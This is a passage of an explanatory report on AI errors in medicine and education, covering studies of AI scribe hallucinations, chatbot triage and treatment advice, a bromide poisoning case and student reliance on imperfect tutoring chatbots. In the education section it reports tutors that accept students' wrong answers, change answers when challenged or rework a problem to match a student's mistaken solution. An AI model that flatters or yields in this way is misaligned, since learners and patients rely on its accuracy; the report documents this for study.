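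Glauser, who interviewed Canadian physicians for the medical publisher JMIR after the audit, reports that some defend scribes as accurate when a physician reviews the notes. The evaluators in Ontario, however, judged the notes before any doctor had corrected them.

### From errors per sentence to errors per note

Asgari and colleagues studied only the drafting stage and counted every sentence. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, finished transcripts of consultations, so none of the errors came from speech recognition. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

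They sorted the 191 hallucinated sentences into four classes:

| Class | What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added something with no basis in the transcript | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 (about 30%) |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | Gave a cause that nobody had stated | 20 (10%) |

The doctors rated the hallucinations in 84 of the 191 sentences (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's care. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for patients and colleagues.

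The doctors marked 286 omissions as major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations, although only 17% of omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of each individual error. The comparison of totals is rough because one missing fact can take up several sentences of a transcript, but a hospital that looked only for invented content would miss much of the risk.

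Changes to the prompt had large effects, though each version produced only 25 notes, so small differences may be due to chance. The version with four major hallucinations included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. The version with one major hallucination replaced this warning with more specific instructions. It required the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to always state whether the patient had drug allergies. It allowed the model to enter "unknown" when the status of a problem was unclear from the transcript. Major omissions also fell from 24 to 10.

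In a separate series of prompts for structured notes, major omissions fell from 61 to none, but the final version still produced two major hallucinations. Having the model list the facts before writing the note increased major omissions from 24 to 47 and multiplied the hallucinations. Developers therefore cannot assume that a reasonable-looking change is safe without testing it.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but the notes in the study averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell at random, the chance of finding at least one in a note of n sentences would be:

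1 − (1 − 0.0147)^n

A note of 29 sentences has a 35% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a long note of 60 sentences has a 59% chance. Major hallucinations made up 0.65% of sentences, which gives a 17% chance of at least one in a note of 29 sentences. A doctor who writes 20 such notes a day would have about seven drafts with a hallucination, three or four of them with a major one. These figures average over all 18 set-ups, including the ones that failed. The best prompt produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, which would be slightly less than one a day for the same doctor.

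Errors tend to cluster in some notes, so fewer notes contain one than this formula predicts. The study of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues gives an idea of the difference. By their estimate, the 565 notes contained about 265 distinct errors, counting omissions as well as hallucinations. Spread at random, 265 errors would affect 37% of the notes. In fact they affected 31%. (Other ways of merging duplicate findings give a higher number of errors and a wider gap.)

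The 31% figure depends heavily on how strictly someone counts errors. Fox and colleagues had an AI model search every note for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one against the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 of 5,898 possible errors survived, many of them duplicates. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts, and confirmed 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the surviving errors. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, which suggests that the models had rejected many real errors.

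To measure the effect of strictness, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and changed only the instructions to the reviewing model. They counted errors in 28% of the notes when the model was strictly instructed to refute a candidate error wherever that was defensible, and in 97% when it was instructed to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. A vendor's claim that a given share of its notes is error-free therefore means little unless the vendor also publishes its rules for counting errors.

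The setting also affects the error rate. None of the three scribes could access a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31% to 25%.

Neither study shows that scribes are worse than doctors at writing notes. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from transcripts, and their notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

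### Scribes in real use

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of their own drafts for errors. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of these drafts and omissions in 18%. Another 9.3% contained details from the conversation that did not belong in the note or that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

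In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physicians rated an error as a serious or imminent risk of harm if uncorrected. One draft stated incorrectly that the patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction, not in the doctor's plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and chose which drafts to rate. They usually rated them within hours of the visit, but relied on their own knowledge of it rather than systematically comparing drafts with a recording. They could report only the errors they noticed, and a fluent invented detail, such as an exact date in place of "last week", is easy to miss. This probably explains part of the gap between their 11.5% and the 35% calculated from the sentence-by-sentence study, which also used a different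 model.

According to the vendor's data on 960 of the notes, the physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. They may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to correct, since they found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. However, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, and differences in the quality of the drafts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

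Clinicians nevertheless like these tools. A Canadian national programme offered primary care clinicians a free one-year scribe licence, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. They have since used scribes in over 11.5 million patient encounters. In an independent evaluation that the C.D. Howe Institute describes, about 90% of clinicians rated the tool valuable, and about 80% said it significantly reduced their mental load.

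Studies of burnout support the same conclusion. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed participants at several US centres and found that the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have other causes. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* summarises stronger evidence from a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians. Physicians with either scribe reported a significantly lower task load than those without one.

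AI scribes save less time than many users believe. Crawford said that Ontario doctors with scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week, according to CJME. But a study that followed clinicians at five US hospitals for more than two years found modest reductions in documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports the saving as about 13 to 16 minutes per eight-hour session, with no significant change in record-keeping outside working hours. Over five sessions, that is little more than an hour a week.

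*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found the same gap within a single medical group. Most of its clinicians reported saving hours each week, but software logs showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in a simulation, a scribe cut clinicians' documentation time by 69% but did not significantly shorten the encounters overall. This may explain the gap, since clinicians who type less during a visit may feel they have saved a lot of time even if their working day is no shorter.

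The five-hospital study did not assess the notes' quality, so it can't show whether clinicians saved time by writing less or by checking less. Closer checking would reduce the time saved. For a doctor who writes 20 notes in a session, a saving of 15 minutes is 45 seconds per note.

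## Wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment

AI scribes document past consultations, but clinicians and patients also ask language models what to do next, such as which test to order or whether a symptom can wait. A wrong answer can injure the patient as soon as someone follows it.

Much wrong advice is not hallucination in the strict sense. A model can write only true sentences but omit the test that would have found the disease, or read every laboratory value correctly but judge an emergency to be mild. Most studies of medical advice therefore count errors or potential harm instead of hallucinations. They seldom distinguish bad recommendations based on invented facts from those based on poor judgement.

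### Advice to clinicians

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on the kind of question that a primary care doctor sends to a specialist. The cases came from written consultations at Stanford, in which the specialist answers from the patient's record without seeing the patient. The researchers altered details that might identify anyone, and specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten fields, such as cardiology and dermatology.

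To score the answers, the researchers listed actions, good or bad, that a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29, all board-certified and 23 of them specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating of the action | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
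| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Nothing | None |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. One language model matched each system's written plan to the list, and another reviewed the matches. The models' results agreed with physicians' judgments about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

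The latest version of the study covers 20 language models that were recent in spring 2026 and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and an even larger share in weaker models. The rest were wrong recommendations.

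In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after reacting to an infusion with a rash, shaking and unstable blood pressure. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive drugs. Gemini's advice was unsafe because, as GPT-5.5 noted, the guidance after such a severe reaction is to stop the drug. The advice did not depend on an invented drug or symptom, and a doctor who checked the guideline would have found the problem.

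Checking each sentence of a plan against the guideline could miss an omission, such as an urgent referral, because the sentences that are present may all agree with the guideline. To find the gap, the program or the doctor needs an independent standard for what a complete plan contains.

Wu and colleagues describe the severe-harm rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of real clinical events, so they do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would come to severe harm. Harm would follow only if a doctor treated the output as a complete plan. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the text implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. However, the models did worse when physicians added details to a case that should not have changed the advice, such as irrelevant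 medical history, and real records contain many such details.

How serious these rates are also depends on what would happen without AI. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any model's advice. But a doctor without AI would normally do something, so the randomised part of the study gives a better comparison. In it, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, using conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any resource they liked for two.

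Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Those who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's. However, the scoring favours complete written plans, and busy doctors may know more than they write down. The cases were also puzzling but mostly non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

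A second model can correct some of the errors. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's plan, the plan improved if the final reviewer was a strong model. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work, but badly arranged combinations could do worse than a single good model.

### A safety net in Nairobi

None of this shows what happens with real patients. The largest study of that question is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), which compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care network in Nairobi. Only some of the 106 clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then practice under supervision for a year, provide most of the care at Penda.

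AI Consult reads the record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means it has found no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but still makes the decision. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to withdraw an unnecessary antibiotic. The tool ran on GPT-4o, with instructions that included Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols.

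Independent physicians then read the records and rated the care. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests than clinicians without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, and that most of these errors still occurred with the tool.

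Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, as clinicians corrected problems before the software could flag them.

The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters worked from written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to document more fully, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

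AI Consult's design probably explains some of its safety. The clinician sees the patient and makes a plan, and the software comments on that plan. If the software misses something, the patient generally receives the same care as without it. When a doctor asks a model to write the plan, anything the model omits can be left out of the treatment. Penda also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians used an earlier version, which gave feedback only when they clicked a button, in about 60% of visits, and they often ignored its correct advice. The gains from the newer version grew after Penda began actively encouraging its use.

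### How an answer led to bromide poisoning

When a patient asks a chatbot for medical advice, usually no clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury of this kind. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

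Blood tests showed a very high chloride level, but the reading was false because the common laboratory test for chloride also detects bromide. The doctors worked out the cause with the help of poison control specialists. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the top of the reference range. Bromide salts were once common in sedatives, and at high doses they cause psychosis.

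Once he had improved, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and remained stable two weeks after discharge.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what it told him. News accounts sometimes go further than the evidence. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the chatbot suggested the swap, but the doctors thought the statement he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. Based on the dates, they believed he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it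 gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

If the man received a similar answer, it may have contained no false sentence, since bromide does replace chloride in some cleaning products and pool treatments. A sentence-by-sentence check for hallucinations could therefore have found nothing wrong. The answer became dangerous when he applied it to food, and a question about his purpose might have prevented that. His own reasoning also contributed, since he had studied nutrition and regarded the diet as a personal experiment.

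More recent chatbots handle the question better. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, when a journalist tried it in August 2025, ChatGPT first asked him to clarify his goal and gave reducing dietary salt as one of the choices. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots, and none repeated the error (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). He rated the answers as good but found omissions that a reader could not see. This was one writer's informal test, but it fits the much larger share of omissions in the NOHARM results.

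Besides the electrode example, ECRI reports that chatbots have given wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted inferior medical supplies and invented body parts. An invented body part is clearly a fabrication but is hard to act on, whereas the advice on electrode placement used real anatomy and could have burned someone. ECRI chooses its annual hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. It ranked chatbots first based on expert judgement about risk, and the announcement gives no count of injuries.

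### Members of the public with a chatbot

A chatbot can also fail to convey the right answer to a user even when it is able to produce it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

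When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They mentioned one in about 69% of their conversations with participants, but fewer than 34.5% of those participants' final answers included one. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for those with one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while every group of participants, with or without a chatbot, did so less than half the time.

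The drop from 95% to 69% arose largely because participants did not give the models the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message described the problem only partly in 16. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. The further drop to below 34.5% occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

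The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or press harder for an answer. A newer model might also ask better questions. But greater medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, since these models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the facts.

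### Emergencies and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The test used 60 short cases, each presented in 16 variations with different details, such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

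The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 responses were to variations of four cases, which covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate was about 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so the 52% average is a poor estimate for either condition. ChatGPT Health made no such error in another 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

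The asthma errors came from misjudging urgency, and a check for false facts would have found little to correct. ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough. But it discounted the sign, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the responses to non-urgent cases, usually a scheduled appointment and never a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change when the case included a remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor. The most troubling result concerned a man who reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his account, but in none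 when it also included normal laboratory results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test had required a single letter as the answer and had forbidden the chatbot to ask questions. They gave the original cases to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself, and varied the format. The models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17% of responses under the original instructions, 21% when they answered a patient-style message with a letter, and 50% when they answered the same message in free text.

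The rise to 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those free-text answers recommended same-day care. The scale had no same-day level, so the graders had to place the advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency also depended on something the patient was to check or report, such as a new symptom, and a single-message test cannot score what would happen next.

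Format made an even larger difference in a separate asthma scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter but in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across the full set of 60 cases, however, free-text answers scored slightly worse than answers in the original format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not conclude that natural conversation fixes triage errors. Their results show that the 52% figure does not represent chatbots in general, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since it gave dangerous advice on asthma under the conditions of the original test.

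A later benchmark of respiratory questions found lower rates for newer models. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Among the 50 responses to high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22% respectively. People with the same symptoms can therefore get safer or riskier advice depending on which chatbot they use.

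### Questions that invite misinformation

Chatbots do worse on subjects where the internet contains a lot of bad advice. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and they published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that the experts judged 30% somewhat problematic and a further 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic.

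CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation or advice that goes against medical standards. The finding that half the answers were problematic therefore may not hold for ordinary health questions. People do ask leading questions, though, especially when they have read a false claim and want it confirmed. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists among them Gemini 2.0, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old when the test took place. The five chatbots did not differ significantly overall, although Grok gave more answers that were highly problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*.

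Some patients use chatbots that a third party has customised. OpenAI's store lets anyone publish a version of ChatGPT with its own name and instructions, and Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical versions there in January 2026. They tested 1,500 and rated 25% to 30% of them low in factual accuracy, although the test was limited because it repeated a single clinical scenario five times and relied on automated scoring. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy was unrelated to the number of conversations or to reviews, so neither would help a patient choose an accurate one. About 91% of all the medical versions had no user ratings.

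### Counting errors and weighing harm

The number of errors in chatbot answers can be a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Eight of 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none contained potentially harmful advice, according to *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues tested four older chatbots on patients' requests for advice. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. Chatbots can also rank differently by problematic answers than by unsafe ones. Llama had the highest share of problematic answers but the same unsafe rate as GPT-4o.

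NOHARM addresses this by weighting errors by severity. A mild error counts as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. If one model makes ten mild errors and another makes one severe error, a plain count makes the first look ten times worse, but the weighted totals are 10 and 24, so the second ranks lower. The actual score also gives credit for correct recommendations. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights do not measure how many people each type of error injures or how badly.

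Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tries to measure risk without asking whether an answer is correct. A program searches each answer for phrases that could cause harm if someone acted on them, such as an instruction to stop a medicine, a dose or a recommendation to avoid medical care. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score for an answer is:

sum of the weights of the phrases found / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer in tokens))

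The division stops answers from scoring higher just because they are long. With natural logarithms, a single phrase of weight 3 gives a score of about 0.61 in a 50-token answer and 0.48 in a 200-token answer. A second measure compares the answer with the question to find risky instructions that have little to do with what the patient asked.

Unlike a plain count, this method separates a harmless slip about history from an unsupported instruction to double a dose. But it also raises the score of good advice, because "go to the emergency room" is one of the phrases it flags. It can also miss dangerous omissions. If a patient describes hours of chest tightness and the chatbot offers only sympathy, the answer may contain no risky phrase and score zero. NOHARM's results suggest that such omissions are the more common danger. Doshi presents the score as a way to compare models, not to detect hallucinations.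 He tested it on FLAN-T5 and Phi-3-mini, small models far weaker than the chatbots people use now, so his results are less useful than the method itself.

Judging the severity of harm requires people or a detailed guide that people have written. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using panels of language models to score harm, cites an experiment in which different models' absolute scores showed almost no agreement (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). The NOHARM grader did far better, but its task was easier because physicians had already decided how harmful each action or omission would be. The software only had to check whether the action was in the plan.

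### The number of people injured

No source yet gives the number of patients whom wrong AI advice has injured. An estimate would have to multiply four quantities:

injuries = answers given × share with a dangerous error × share of those that people follow × chance that following one causes injury

The first is very large, given how many people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. Researchers have measured the second only on test questions, many of them chosen for their difficulty. The third and fourth are almost unknown. The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that people often do not use what a chatbot tells them, so they avoid some bad advice but also miss some good advice. A full account would also have to subtract the injuries that chatbots prevent, for example by persuading someone with a stroke to call an ambulance, but nobody has counted those.

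Case reports cannot fill the gap because doctors publish the unusual ones. Bromide poisoning is so rare today that the doctors looked for an explanation, and they learned of ChatGPT's role only after the patient was well enough to describe it. If a chatbot tells someone with asthma to wait two days and the person gets worse and goes to hospital, the record will probably show a severe asthma attack. It will not mention the chatbot unless a clinician asks about it and writes down the answer.

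## False information in teaching and learning

A student usually asks a chatbot to explain something because they do not understand it yet, so they lack the knowledge to notice a mistake in the answer, whereas a doctor who receives wrong advice can compare it with years of training. A student who learns a wrong rule for reading a graph, for example, will apply it to later problems and may find later lessons confusing because those lessons depend on the correct rule.

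### Whether learners notice errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The lead researcher describes the experiment in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. A button under every chatbot answer let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

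On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

These scores come from practice with the chatbot available, so some of the gap may reflect people following a wrong answer without believing it. The scores also do not show how long any false belief lasted. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered participants' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so who encountered errors was not decided entirely at random, and other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. But the gap is large, and the participants had better means of checking answers than most students doing homework.

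False information remains a problem even when the error rate is low. Suppose a tutoring chatbot gives one wrong answer in every hundred, and a student reads 500 of its answers in a year. The student would see about five errors and, at a 15% detection rate, would be expected to report fewer than one.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for experts, but beginners may not know anything that conflicts with a wrong answer. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially on topics that were new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while those who had used chatbots less and those who were not native English speakers reported fewer errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and people who knew little about the subject.

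Distrusting chatbots can also lead to mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Those who trusted chatbots more did worse when its answer was wrong, but better when it was right. People who considered themselves familiar with chatbots also did worse when the answer was wrong. This finding seems to contradict the statistics experiment, in which experienced users caught more errors, but people may judge their own familiarity badly. The finding is also a reason to doubt that the confidence of frequent users in KFF's health survey reflects any skill at spotting mistakes.

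Students often know in general that chatbots make things up. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise a hallucination. More than half of the comments described intuition, such as noticing that an answer is illogical or doesn't make sense. The same students said that chatbots can be convincing when wrong, and intuition is little help in detecting convincing errors.

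The rest of the comments described checking, mostly against lecture slides, books or other sources. About three in ten of these involved asking the same model again, which can expose a guess but not an error that the model repeats. Asking for more detail can also make matters worse. Several students described models that returned to the same error or changed their answers when challenged. One noticed that a model may rework the problem to match a student's wrong solution.

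Noticing a tutor's mistake may do little to lower a student's trust. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) examined how computer science students reacted to tutors they believed were human or AI. One student wrote that a piece of code removed non-text items, when it removed the text. The AI tutor accepted this as conceptually correct. The student realised the mistake only when the tutor displayed model answers, and then called it "expected". Participants rated a tutor lower if they thought it had made a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down.

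Children may also mean something different by trust. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 children and teenagers build their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots to sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, though this comparison is tentative because the two groups had only 24 and 15 members. Some participants deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they did what their makers intended. A teacher who tells a class to use only trustworthy chatbots may therefore need to explain what "trustworthy" means.

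Changing how a chatbot writes helps somewhat. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led fewer learners to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer does not help learners tell right answers from wrong ones, and it may lead some to stop using the tool. Tiffany Li, who led both experiments, suggests introducing such chatbots only once students know the basics of a topic.

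Reliance on a chatbot may also weaken the ability to judge information without one. MIT News describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy without help had fallen by 15 percentage points, although about a quarter of them felt they were improving. The study did not test schoolwork, but the same could happen to a student who always asks a chatbot whether a solution is right.

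### Errors in explanations and marking

Outright inventions seem to be a small share of the errors language models make when tutoring or marking. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on answers to statistics exams. Fewer than five pieces contained a hallucination in the narrow sense. In one, the model added birds and fishes to a table of dog and cat owners. Wrong or insufficient explanations of statistical concepts were more common.

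A student can easily spot some of these errors. If the model rejects an answer of €0.30 because the key says 30 cents, most students will see that they were right, and the extra thought may help them learn. A fluent but wrong explanation of a concept is more harmful because the student has no reason to question it. Some of the explanations were true but left out something the course was meant to teach. Counting only invented facts would therefore have made this feedback look much better than it was.

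A tutor also has to judge the student's work. *EduWild* (2026) classifies the failures of chatbots that teachers had configured for their classes. In a "missed error", the chatbot overlooks or confirms a mistake, for example by telling a pupil who wrote 7 × 8 = 54 that this is exactly right. In a "false error", it rejects a correct answer, such as a valid proof that differs from the reference solution. Other failures concern teaching. An explanation of division that uses limits may be true, but a pupil who has never seen a fraction will learn nothing from it.

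Errors that a model misses in a learner's work resemble the details planted in the Mount Sinai experiments. They are probably worse for the learner than a wrong fact in an explanation, because praise for the work leaves the learner no reason to check it.

### Fabricated references

False or non-existent sources were the most commonly reported hallucination problem in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, accounting for nearly a quarter of the 87 comments on hallucination. Models may still make other errors more often. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that students can catch a false reference by looking it up, but miss flaws in reasoning that only an expert would see.

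Because references are easy to check, it is more striking when fabricated ones survive in official documents. On 28 August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released the final report of its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, colleges and universities. Two education specialists, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, led the work, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). The 418-page report took 18 months and made 110 recommendations. One was to teach students and educators about AI, including its ethics and responsible use.

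Educators soon found that at least 15 of the education plan's sources did not exist, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes the original report by the broadcaster CBC, which gives the example of *Schoolyard Games*, cited as a 2008 National Film Board film but never made. The other fabrications included journal articles.

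Officials disagreed about how this had happened. Bernard Davis, then the education minister, acknowledged the errors but insisted that nobody had used AI to create the report, according to the radio station VOCM. He did not think the errors cast doubt on the report's credibility. Dale Lambe, the president of the teachers' association, said the errors were making teachers look at the recommendations differently.

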